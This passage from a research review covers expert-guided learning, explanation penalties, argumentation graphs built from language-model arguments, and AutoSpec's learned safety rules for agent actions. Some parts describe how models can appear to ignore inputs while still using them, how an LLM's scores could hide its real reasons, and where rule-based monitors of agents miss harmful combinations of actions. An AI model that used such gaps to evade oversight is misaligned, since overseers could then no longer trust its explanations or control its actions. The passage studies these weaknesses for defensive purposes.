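| 2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

A random label is right half the time, so replacing 20% of the labels with random ones makes about 10% of all labels wrong. The last row is therefore closest to the cited error rate for benefit decisions, and in that row ABCN2's advantage is less than two percentage points.

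The arguments themselves contained no errors. The researchers had collected them in the first experiment, when all the labels were correct. With noisy data, the loop would often select examples because their labels were wrong, and the expert would then have to explain a decision that had no good explanation. An attentive expert might notice and correct the label, but this would take time. The experiment shows that good arguments help an algorithm learn from noisy data, but it does not show that the loop could have obtained those arguments from the same data.

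### Classifying animals

Možina also used a public data set of 101 animals in seven classes, such as mammals and reptiles. CN2's rules correctly classified slightly more than 90% of about 30 test animals. The loop first selected the tortoise. The argument, taken from an encyclopedia, was that the tortoise is a reptile because it has a backbone and lays eggs. Birds and fish have these features too, so ABCN2 added that a reptile has no feathers and does not live in water. These additions aren't true of all reptiles, but they worked for the animals in the data.

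The loop then selected the sea snake, which exposed an error in the data, where it was listed as an animal that doesn't breathe. The third example was the newt, and the argument was that it is an amphibian because it has a backbone, lays eggs and lives in water. With the arguments for the tortoise and the newt, the rules classified every test animal correctly.

### Predicting deaths from infection

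Another experiment concerned 298 patients over 65 with infections, 34 of whom died. A physician who had treated them gave arguments for 32 of the patients who died. The physician chose these examples before any learning took place, so the experiment didn't test the refinement loop.

ABCN2 was about as accurate as CN2, but accuracy is not very informative here because always predicting survival would be right 88.6% of the time. ABCN2's estimated probabilities were better than those of CN2 and three other methods, both at ranking patients who died above those who survived and in average squared error. The physician's arguments were useful to the algorithm but could not replace it. A model that only counted the arguments was right just over 40% of the time, partly because the physician had explained only deaths.

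One of the rules shows how an argument can improve an estimate. CN2 and ABCN2 both predicted death for patients who had few blood platelets and could not move about. Six of the seven patients covered by this rule died, or 86%. An algorithm that tries thousands of rules will find some that fit well by luck, so Možina's version of the algorithms corrects for the number of rules tried. The corrected estimate was 47% for CN2, which searched through all the conditions, and 67% for ABCN2, which started from the physician's argument about platelets and had to add only one condition. The higher estimate is justified if the physician named platelets because of medical knowledge, and less so if the physician had noticed the pattern in these same patients.

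The physician could not say which set of rules was easier to understand. Možina attributes this to the number of arguments. For one patient, the physician had given 11 reasons for the death, but a rule needed to include only one of them. The arguments therefore did little to make the rules resemble the physician's explanation.

### Finding new attributes in chess

*Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to the "bad bishop", a bishop whose own pawns stand in its way. Chess players agree on the general idea but find it hard to define. A master and a woman grandmaster, both co-authors, judged the black bishop in 200 positions and considered it bad in 78. ABCN2 learned from half of the positions, each described by about 100 attributes from the chess program Crafty. Without arguments, it classified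 about 72% of the other half correctly.

In the first position the loop selected, the rules wrongly classified a bishop as bad. The experts explained that pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. Crafty's mobility attribute could not express this because it counted all the pieces in the bishop's way. The researchers therefore wrote a new attribute that counted only pawns, and added the argument that this kind of mobility was high.

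Next, the program searched for a counterexample to the argument. It found a bishop that was also mobile but that the experts had called bad, and asked them to explain the difference. They pointed to the pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, especially those in the centre. This led to a second new attribute and a longer argument, from which ABCN2 learned the following rule:

`IF pawn_mobility >= 4 AND bad_pawns <= 32 THEN bishop = not bad`

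The rule covered 39 of the 100 training positions, and the experts had judged the bishop "not bad" in all 39. The experts had said only that mobility was high and that there were few bad pawns, and the algorithm found the threshold for each.

Some explanations were too complicated to use. In one position, the experts said the bishop was not bad, because it and the queen could together threaten the opponent's king. Expressing this would have taken several sophisticated attributes, so the program moved on to another counterexample.

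After eight rounds, with seven arguments and five new attributes, ABCN2 classified about 95% of the test positions correctly. The new attributes explain part of this improvement. When the researchers gave them to CN2, decision trees and logistic regression, all three became more accurate, though none did as well as ABCN2. The attributes may be as valuable to an overseer as the arguments, because ILP can't use a predicate that nobody has thought of, and asking an expert to explain a mistake is one way to find such predicates.

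### How strong is the evidence?

The table shows the experiments for which accuracy figures are available, including three more from Možina's thesis:

| Task | Test cases | Argumented examples | Accuracy without arguments | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefit | 720 | 7 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Animals | about 30 | 2 | just over 90% | 100% |
| Bad bishops | 100 | 7 | 72% | 95% |
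| Japanese credit applications | about 38 | 5 | 76% | 89% |
| Companies' payment records | 2,500 | 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
| Heart disease | about 185 | 10 | 71% | 75% |

Accuracy rose every time, but several of the gains were small, amounting to about three animals, five credit applicants and seven heart patients. Možina concedes that there are too few experiments for a valid statistical comparison, because each one takes up an expert's time.

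Some of these tests also favoured the method. In the Japanese credit data, the "expert" was a set of rules that a company's staff had supplied, which classified 83% of the applicants correctly. For the companies' payment records, the arguments came from the rules experts had given for classifying the companies. One rule was that a company has a bad record if it has paid late more often than on time. CN2 can't compare two attributes, so the researchers added an attribute that made this comparison. The two arguments and the new attribute reduced the number of learned rules from 40 to 6, but real experts can't usually state the correct rule so exactly.

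In the heart disease experiment, the arguments came from what the researchers remembered from school, newspapers and the internet. ABCN2 became more accurate than logistic regression, which was right 72% of the time, but logistic regression still gave slightly better probabilities.

The evidence that arguments make rules easier to understand is even weaker. In the welfare experiment, anyone can compare the rules with the real conditions and see that the rules improved. The chess experts said that the final rules were closer to their own understanding, but they had also provided the labels and the arguments. The physician, who was in the best position to judge the infection rules, saw no clear difference.

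### What if the arguments are wrong?

To test how much bad arguments reduce accuracy, Možina attached random arguments to examples from 25 public data sets. Each chosen example received up to five arguments, with up to five reasons each. Averaged over the data sets, accuracy was 85.9% with no arguments and 85.8% when 20 examples had random arguments. Accuracy did not change by more than about two percentage points on any data set, and statistical tests showed no significant difference.

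A random argument probably does little damage because the algorithm has to include it in only one rule. If the reasons have nothing to do with the label, the algorithm can add other conditions until the rule fits, and the rule may then cover few other examples.

Možina concludes that an expert's arguments can't significantly reduce accuracy, since they should be better than random ones, but excludes experts who deliberately give false arguments. The conclusion goes further than the evidence, because experts' mistakes aren't random. Suppose that loan officers regularly refuse people from one neighbourhood, and give the neighbourhood as their reason. Their arguments would fit the data well, because the same officers made the decisions. ABCN2 would learn a rule that is accurate and easy to read but discriminates against the neighbourhood. The rule would help an overseer investigate how the officers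 decide, but would be harmful if the bank used it for new applicants.

The test measured only accuracy, but the main purpose of arguments is to produce rules with sensible reasons. A rule that includes an irrelevant reason can still classify every case correctly, as the rule about blond hair does. Random arguments could therefore make the rules much worse as explanations without affecting accuracy.

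### The cost in experts' time

The studies report how many arguments they needed but not how many hours those arguments took. Most needed between two and ten, far fewer than the number of training examples. The infection study needed explanations for 32 patients, which is nearly the number who died.

The chess experts also tried to define a bad bishop by writing rules themselves. They found this slow and difficult, and their rules classified only 56% of the test positions correctly. Calling every bishop "not bad" would have been correct for about 61%. The refinement loop was easier for them because they had to consider only what mattered in one position at a time.

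Možina assumes that a knowledge engineer will translate the expert's words into attributes, since some steps would be difficult to automate. Some time also goes to examples that turn out to be useless, because those with the largest errors are often outliers that even an expert can't explain. Možina therefore recommends choosing more typical misclassified examples.

Sometimes a case that nobody can explain reveals an error. Groznik, Guid and colleagues (2013), in *Elicitation of neurological knowledge with argument-based machine learning*, used the method to develop a system to help neurologists diagnose tremors. According to Možina, when the physician was asked during the loop to explain one patient's diagnosis, the physician realised that strong symptoms had been overlooked in the original examination, and changed the diagnosis.

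In his thesis, Možina also tried taking arguments from Wikipedia instead of from an expert. The program counted how often the names of an animal class and an attribute occurred in the same sentence. If "bird" and "feathers" appeared together more often than expected by chance, having feathers became a reason for calling an animal a bird. In repeated tests on the animal data, these arguments raised accuracy from 94.5% to 96.8%. Such arguments would now be much easier to produce with a language model, but they would probably repeat common knowledge and might miss the reasons behind a particular organisation's decisions.

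### Later uses

*Automated Feedback Generation for Argument-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Guid, Pavlič and Možina, 2019) later applied the method to teaching students to judge whether a company is creditworthy. A financial expert first went through ten rounds of the loop with data on 325 Slovenian companies and contributed nine new attributes, such as the ratio of debt to assets. Students then had to explain the difficult cases using these attributes. If a student argued that a company had a good credit score because its share of equity was high, the program could respond with companies that had high equity but bad scores. With the students' arguments, the rules reached accuracies of up to 97%.

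This appears to be one of the last published applications of ABCN2. Since 2020, researchers have mostly combined arguments and learning in other ways. For instance, Prentzas, Gavrielidou and colleagues use a related approach in *Argumentation-based Explainable Machine Learning (ArgEML)* to predict whether a gynaecological tumour is malignant. Others have applied the idea to neural networks. The review *Argumentation and Machine Learning* finds that this research still relies mainly on small, simple data sets. It also criticises the shortage of available software and of studies that test whether arguments help the people who use them.

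## Can experts' reasons test and correct a neural model?

ABCN2 can use an expert's reasons because a reason can become a condition in a rule. A neural network has no explicit conditions, but an expert can still test whether it has learned a particular reason. Some methods can also train the network to ignore a wrong reason.

### Tests that depend on one condition

Steging and colleagues repeated Bench-Capon's welfare experiment with modern software, running each set-up 50 times. They tested the networks separately on the age condition and the distance condition. Each test used 40,000 claimants who met the other five conditions.

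The networks trained on one of Bench-Capon's two versions of the data, and the ordinary test uses the version in which ineligible claimants may fail several conditions. These are the results for networks with one hidden layer, and larger networks did about as well:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, may fail several | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
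| 2,400 cases, fail exactly one | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, may fail several | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, fail exactly one | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half of the claimants in the distance test are eligible, so the first networks did no better on it than a program that accepts everyone. Giving them 20 times as much data of the same kind raised their scores on the two dedicated tests by 8 and 14 percentage points. Keeping the data set small but changing its cases raised those scores by 34 and 36 points, though accuracy on the ordinary test fell by three points.

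The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant inputs, the networks scored around 98% or higher on the dedicated tests with either kind of data. In the full problem, the shortcut in the easier data made both conditions almost unnecessary.

A dedicated test can also have gaps. The age test uses only ages that are multiples of five, so a network that accepted women from 56 and men from 61 would get a perfect score.

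Steging and colleagues also tested a real law, the Dutch tort law under which a person who commits a wrongful act may have to repair the damage. They expressed it as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples, covering about 35% of those cases, scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test.

One test was dedicated to imputability, which is whether the act can be attributed to the person. The networks scored 91% to 94%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 87.5%, because that share of the cases involved a duty to repair the damage. All the mistakes were in the remaining cases, and the scores imply that the networks got between half and three-quarters of those wrong. Steging and colleagues put the error rate on those cases even higher, at 87.5%, based on the average output of their largest network. The training data help explain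 the errors, because only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. A training set with 250 no-duty cases would contain about four of them.

Steging and colleagues planned to construct such tests more systematically, using knowledge of the domain and of how often different cases occur. When nobody can write the conditions down, experts can at least judge a model's reasons. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) does this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students rate language models' written assessments against the court's own, separately from whether the models predicted the outcome. Such ratings can expose poor legal reasoning. But unlike a dedicated test, they don't show what a model's decision depends on, because the model could write a good assessment that had no effect on its decision.

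### Penalising a network for using the wrong inputs

If a test shows that a network relies on something it shouldn't, developers can change the training data or tell the training algorithm which inputs to ignore. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. The patients with asthma in the data had done well because they had received better care.

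Their method adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

`loss = − Σ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σ ( Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²`

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. pₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if the expert marked input i as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in that input would change the log probabilities. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

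Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays using a single weighted sum, in which the brightness of a hospital's tag has a weight of 2. For two classes, the derivative is the weight multiplied by 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of pneumonia. If p is 90%, the derivative is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking the weight. If p is exactly 50%, the derivative is zero whatever the weight, so the penalty has no effect on such cases.

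An expert can mark different inputs in different examples, which is useful when an input matters only in some of them. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the penalty got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% when there were no squares. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty solved this problem.

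They also made small coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images made the network switch to the top-row rule. As few as 50 marked images were enough if every training step included some of them. With a weaker penalty or fewer marked images, the network often used a mixture of both rules, so a partial correction can leave some of the unwanted behaviour.

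#### Letting the expert respond to the model

In interactive versions, such as one Schramowski and colleagues published in 2020, the expert sees which parts of an input affected a prediction and marks any that should not have, so they needn't mark everything in advance. The network then trains again with these marks. Unlike ABCN2's refinement loop, this can reveal a bad reason behind a correct answer.

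Ross and colleagues have a version of their method for experts who can't say beforehand which inputs are irrelevant. After training a network, the program marks the inputs the network was most sensitive to and trains a second network that has to avoid them. It repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. The expert then chooses among networks that are similarly accurate for different reasons. On the coloured images, the second network learned the rule about the top row, and the third did no better than guessing because no rules were left.

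### Networks that satisfy the penalty but use the input anyway

The penalty applies only to tiny changes around the training examples. Suppose a hospital tag is either absent (s = 0) or present (s = 1) in every X-ray, and contributes this amount to the network's output:

`3s² − 2s³`

The slope is 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1. The network is therefore not penalized, even though adding the tag raises its output by 1.

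Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found this problem in a small network with two inputs, one of them forbidden. At nearly every training point, small changes in the forbidden input hardly affected the network's output. But the boundary between the two classes curved between those points, so larger changes could change the answer. They also proved, for a different type of model, that the penalty works across all inputs only if the model is very smooth, meaning its output can't change sharply anywhere. Making a model that smooth can reduce its accuracy.

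Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and require the same answer. For the X-rays, this could mean altering the tag but keeping the diagnosis the same. Training can use random changes, search for the change that does the most damage, or calculate bounds that cover every change within a given range. The bounds resemble those in neural network verifiers, and Heo and colleagues recommend them only for small networks. Ross and colleagues had avoided this approach because someone has to decide which changes to make.

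Random changes work less well when there are many forbidden inputs. Heo and colleagues analyse a linear model in which D irrelevant inputs all equal the correct answer, while the one relevant input equals it only approximately. After training with random changes to the irrelevant inputs, the weight of the relevant input is:

`K / (K + D)`

K is higher when the relevant input is more precise. If K is 10, the relevant input gets 91% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant input, but 10% when there are 90. Random changes to many inputs tend to cancel out, so together those inputs remain a reliable clue. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining random changes with the original penalty. The combination reduced the error rate on four data sets by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method.

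A network's sensitivities can also mislead in the other direction, because a developer could train it to appear to ignore an input that it still uses. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes image classifiers trained so that their gradients, the same kind of derivatives that Ross and colleagues penalise, pointed to an arbitrary patch in the top left corner. These classifiers were as accurate as normally trained ones. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) calls such gradient-based explanations an unreliable signal for training and presents a method intended to make them more stable.

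An overseer can better test a correction by changing the forbidden input in new examples and seeing whether the model's answers change, as Ross and colleagues did by randomising the grey squares. A low penalty doesn't prove that the correction has worked.

### Reading a network as a graph of arguments

The expert's marks only show what a network should ignore. Some researchers have used argumentation frameworks to look for reasons for and against a decision in the network itself. These frameworks are graphs of arguments that attack or support one another, with a method for deciding which arguments prevail. In a quantitative framework, each argument starts with a strength from 0 to 1, called its base score. Supporting arguments raise this strength and attacking arguments lower it.

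Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that some ordinary networks already have this form. The result covers feedforward networks, in which information flows in one direction, with units that use the logistic curve φ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each unit becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight an attack. A unit's bias b becomes a base score of φ(b). The strength of an argument with base score β is then:

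`strength = φ( ln(β / (1 − β)) + Σ wᵢ sᵢ )`

The sum runs over the arguments that attack or support a given argument, with strengths sᵢ and weights wᵢ. Suppose an argument has a base score of 0.5, a supporter with strength 0.8 and weight 2, and an attacker with strength 0.5 and weight −1. The logarithm is 0 and the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the argument's strength is 0.75, the same number that the corresponding unit would output.

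The translation also has properties that researchers in argumentation consider desirable. For example, an attacker and a supporter of equal strength and weight cancel each other out, and an argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score.

The graph always gives the same output as the network, but this doesn't make it an explanation. Bench-Capon's network with 12 hidden units would become a graph with 77 arguments and 780 attacks and supports, one for each weight, and would be no easier to read than the weights. An input unit might stand for "the claimant is a woman", but a hidden unit has no stated claim, even if it is called an argument. Potyka acknowledges that such networks remain hard to understand because they are large and dense, and sees more promise in starting from a small graph that people can read and training its weights like a network's.

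People can also challenge a result in a readable graph. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a film recommender in which arguments about acting, writing and themes support or attack a recommendation. If a user disagrees with the result, an algorithm calculates how sensitive the result is to each connection's weight, then adjusts the weights until the result reaches the desired value. The algorithm worked well on artificial graphs, including some built to resemble neural networks. In a real network, though, changing the weights to correct one decision would also change others, possibly for the worse.

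### Decisions computed from a language model's arguments

A language model can write the arguments that a neural network's hidden units lack. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use this to judge whether a claim is true:

1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
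2. The language model gives each argument a base score by estimating how valid it is, from 0% to 100%. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate.
3. A fixed formula calculates the strength of the claim. The program outputs "true" if the strength is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

The formula first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers into one number, a, and those of its supporters into another, s. For attackers with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on:

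`a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…`

The calculation for s is the same. If the base score is b, the strength is:

`b + (1 − b)(s − a)   if s is at least a`
`b − b(a − s)   if a is greater than s`

One of the researchers' examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. When they asked the language model Mixtral directly, it answered "false". The argument supporting the claim scored 0.85 and the argument opposing it scored 0.70. The claim ended with a strength of 0.75, so the program answered "true". By the formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71. If it had started at 0.4, the same arguments would have given it a strength of 0.49, and the answer would have been "false".

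A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument, and the program recalculates the result. In one example, the program wrongly rejected a claim because an opposing argument had a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the answer to "true".

Freedman and colleagues prove that such changes never push the result in the wrong direction. For instance, raising the score of an argument for the claim can't weaken the claim. But the change may have no effect. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, a is 1 and further attackers make no difference. The proof doesn't depend on whether the user is right, so a mistaken user can overturn a correct decision just as easily.

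Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, turned the method into a web application with sliders for the scores and buttons for adding arguments. To avoid overwhelming users, it generates at most two layers of arguments below the claim. Each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so the largest graph contains 73 arguments, including the claim. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether inspecting and correcting such arguments saves time compared with working alone, and whether people can find the mistakes.

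### Corrections that carry over to other cases

In these systems, a correction affects only one decision. If the language model uses the same bad argument tomorrow, the user has to correct it again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, address this with a system called ArgEval, which builds its graphs before it sees any cases:

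1. A language model reads policy documents and lists the possible decisions.
2. For each decision, it writes arguments for and against, gives them base scores and states the conditions under which each one applies.
3. When a case arrives, the language model extracts the relevant facts from its description.
4. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet, then calculates the strength of each decision with the same formula as before.

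Every case uses the same graphs, so changing an argument's score in one graph affects all later cases to which that argument applies. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They kept nine of the treatments that the language model found in four clinical guidelines. One argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. The 360 test patients were fictional and covered every combination of four ages, five levels of functioning, three tumour locations, three results of a genetic test and two sexes. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", producing 3,240 labels.

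The table shows how often the systems' scores matched the labels with two language models. For the systems that build graphs, it gives the range across settings.

| System | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked for a score | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| New graph for each patient | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

ArgEval's best result is the highest in the table, but its results vary widely, and an overseer choosing among the eight settings wouldn't know in advance which would work best. A mistake in a shared graph also affects every patient.

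The measure is also lenient. A score matches "recommended" if it is between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" if it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" if it is between 0 and 0.5. If these ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment a score of 0.5 would match all the labels. In the better versions of ArgEval, every treatment starts at 0.5, so a treatment with no applicable arguments would then always count as correct. A second measure, which compares how the systems rank the treatments, avoids this problem. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the version of ArgEval with the most matches scored 0.977, while the same language model scored 0.953 when asked directly.

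#### One correction, 250 more matches

To test global contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval that matched 80.1% of the labels and corrected its recommendations for one patient. The system had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. To fix the radiotherapy ranking, they adjusted the scores of the arguments about it. The arguments about surgery were sound, but the language model had failed to recognise that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the descriptions of two of the facts the model had to extract.

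The share of matching labels across all patients rose to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 labels. The ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The corrected version matched about three more labels than the language model did when asked directly.

This is good evidence that a correction can carry over to other patients, but the test was an easy one. A third of the fictional patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could affect 120 of them. Real patients vary more. The researchers also knew the right answer for the patient whose case they corrected. A clinician's wrong correction would spread in the same way, so rerunning a set of test cases after each change would be sensible.

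### How much of the decision does the graph explain?

Freedman et al. and Dejl et al. describe their graphs as faithful explanations. This is correct for the last step, because the decision follows from the arguments and scores by arithmetic that anyone can check. By contrast, a language model's answer need not follow from its ordinary written reasoning.

The arguments and base scores, however, come from the same opaque model. The graph shows that an argument received a score of 0.85, but not why. The model might favour an answer for some unstated reason and give higher scores to the arguments that support it. The decision would still follow from the graph, but the graph would not show the real reason.

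Freedman and colleagues' results suggest that much of the accuracy comes from something other than the arguments. The table gives the share of claims that two OpenAI models from 2024 judged correctly. In the last two columns, each claim has one supporting and one opposing argument.

| Claims | Asked directly | Graph, model scores the claim | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (GPT-4o mini) | 78% | 81% | 74% |
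| Multi-step questions (GPT-4o mini) | 77% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical exams (GPT-4o mini) | 74% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical exams (GPT-4o) | 85% | 83% | 74% |

With a neutral starting score, only the arguments can decide the outcome, and accuracy falls by seven to nine percentage points. Across all the models and data sets, the neutral start did worse in 21 of 22 comparisons. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the language model's initial rating of the claim, which the graph records as a single number without a reason. Newer language models may write and score arguments better, but their scores would need the same scrutiny.

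ArgEval leaves less to the language model when a case arrives, because the arguments, scores and conditions are already fixed. An overseer can search the conditions for anything that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's sex. But the language model still extracts the facts from each description, and the patient's sex could influence this step. Suppose it recorded a lower level of functioning for women than for men with the same symptoms. The graph would then recommend different treatments even though none of its conditions refer to sex. A dedicated test like those of Steging and colleagues could detect this by changing only the patient's sex in each description and comparing the extracted facts.

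## Can learned rules constrain what a deployed model does?

A dedicated test can reveal that a patient's sex affects a model's output, but it doesn't prevent this once the model is in use. Developers can limit what a model does by adding a rule to the training loss or by checking each action against a rule at run time. A rule in the training loss makes violations less likely, but nothing enforces it after training ends. A run-time rule blocks every action that matches its conditions, including harmless ones.

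### Rules in the training loss

Ross and colleagues' penalty told a network which inputs to ignore. A logical rule can instead state which combinations of outputs make sense. Suppose a bank's network gives separate probabilities to "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a person", and exactly one of the three should be true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, measure how far a network is from satisfying such a rule:

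`semantic loss = − log Σ ( Π pᵢ · Π (1 − pⱼ) )`

The sum runs over every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies the rule. For each combination, the first product covers the true outputs and the second covers the false ones. The sum is therefore the probability of satisfying the rule if each output were independently set to true with the probability the network gives it, and to false otherwise.

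If the network gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the combinations that satisfy the rule are:

- only "approve": 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
- only "refuse": 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
- only "refer": 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

These add up to 0.572, and the loss is −ln 0.572, or about 0.56. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.04. It would be just as low if "refuse" were the answer with a probability of 0.98, because the semantic loss doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Developers multiply the semantic loss by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss.

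The semantic loss needs no labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled examples. When only 100 pictures of handwritten digits were labelled, the loss raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. It made almost no difference when all the pictures were labelled.

Its effect is often small in other tasks. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), language models wrote the logical rules. When these matched the intended rules, the semantic loss changed the average F1 score by at most 0.02. F1 combines precision and recall:

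`F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)`

The gain was largest, at 0.11 to 0.15, on sudoku, where the rules exclude most answers. One rule from a small language model made the network's outputs less consistent. The same paper tests a layer that enforces the rules when the network makes a prediction, instead of only encouraging the network to follow them during training.

Developers also have to choose how much weight to give the semantic loss. *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026) adjusts this weight while fine-tuning a language model, to balance stable training against learning the rules.

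But a training loss can express some rules that a check on single actions can't enforce. If a robot must eventually return a key, no single action breaks the rule, so the check has nothing to block. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) trains agents on rules of this kind without needing a model of their surroundings.

### Rules that check each action

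A program that checks a model's actions against rules at run time is often called a shield. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions from the agent's options, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

Shields appeal to overseers because they don't require anyone to understand the network. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield depends only on the agent's inputs and outputs, a simplified model of its surroundings, and the rules. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, and if that model is wrong, the shield will block the wrong actions.

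### Revising experts' rules from labelled traces

Language-model agents use tools to run code, edit files or control robots. Experts write rules to block dangerous actions, but these rules stay the same while models, tools and prompts change. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that revises the rules using traces, which are records of an agent's actions. People label each trace safe or unsafe. In practice, these labels could come from users, who often already approve or reject an agent's actions.

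Each predicate is a small program that checks one event in a trace. A rule combines several predicates, and AutoSpec classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule matches any event. It then improves the rules in a loop:

1. Apply the current rules to the labelled traces and collect the errors, which are false alarms and missed unsafe traces.
2. Give these errors to ILASP, the ILP system from the recipe experiments, which finds the simplest combination of predicates that separates the missed traces from the false alarms.
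3. Use these predicates to propose edits, such as adding a condition, an exception or another rule, or dropping a condition.
4. Score each edited set of rules on the labelled traces, by F1 first and then by precision, unresolved errors and number of rules.
5. Keep the best set if its score is higher than before, and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

ILASP therefore only suggests which predicates to use. An edit is kept only if it improves the score on all the labelled traces, not just on the errors that prompted it.

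Ma and colleagues illustrate this with file deletion. In the notation of logic programs, the experts' rule is:

`unsafe(E) :- destructive_os_inst(E).`

This flags every event that contains a destructive instruction, even if the agent is only deleting its own temporary files. If people have labelled such traces safe, AutoSpec can add an exception:

`unsafe(E) :- destructive_os_inst(E), not is_temp_file(E).`

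The new rule still misses unsafe deletions that use rmtree, a Python function that deletes a folder and everything in it. AutoSpec then adds another rule:

`unsafe(E) :- uses_shutil_rmtree(E).`

The exception for temporary files doesn't apply to this last rule, so an agent that uses rmtree on a temporary folder would trigger a false alarm. A reader can spot this from the rules alone, which would be much harder with a neural classifier.

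The paper is unclear about how AutoSpec handles combinations of events. The predicates in a combination must all be true of the same event, but one of the paper's examples combines two predicates that are true at different steps. This matters because reading a password file and contacting an outside server may each be harmless alone but harmful together. A rule that checks one event at a time can catch the combination only if one of its predicates takes earlier events into account.

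### AutoSpec's results

Ma and colleagues used 191 traces of agents running code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 traces of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. Each domain had between 16 and 24 predicates. The table gives the number of false alarms, the number of missed unsafe traces and the F1 score:

| Method | Code: false alarms | Code: missed | Code: F1 | Robots: false alarms | Robots: missed | Robots: F1 |
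|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rules | 31 | 1 | 0.698 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Language-model classifier | 0 | 12 | 0.813 | 9 | 4 | 0.881 |
| Random edits | 32 | 1 | 0.692 | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0 | 26 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec | 2 | 0 | 0.980 | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The experts' rules were too broad for code and too narrow for robots, and AutoSpec corrected both problems. The language-model classifier came closest to AutoSpec on robots, although it had only ten labelled examples.

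However, F1 can be a misleading target. A rule that flagged every robot trace would score 0.684, well above the experts' rules, but it would stop the robots from doing anything. An overseer who doesn't care equally about missed dangers and false alarms would need a different measure.

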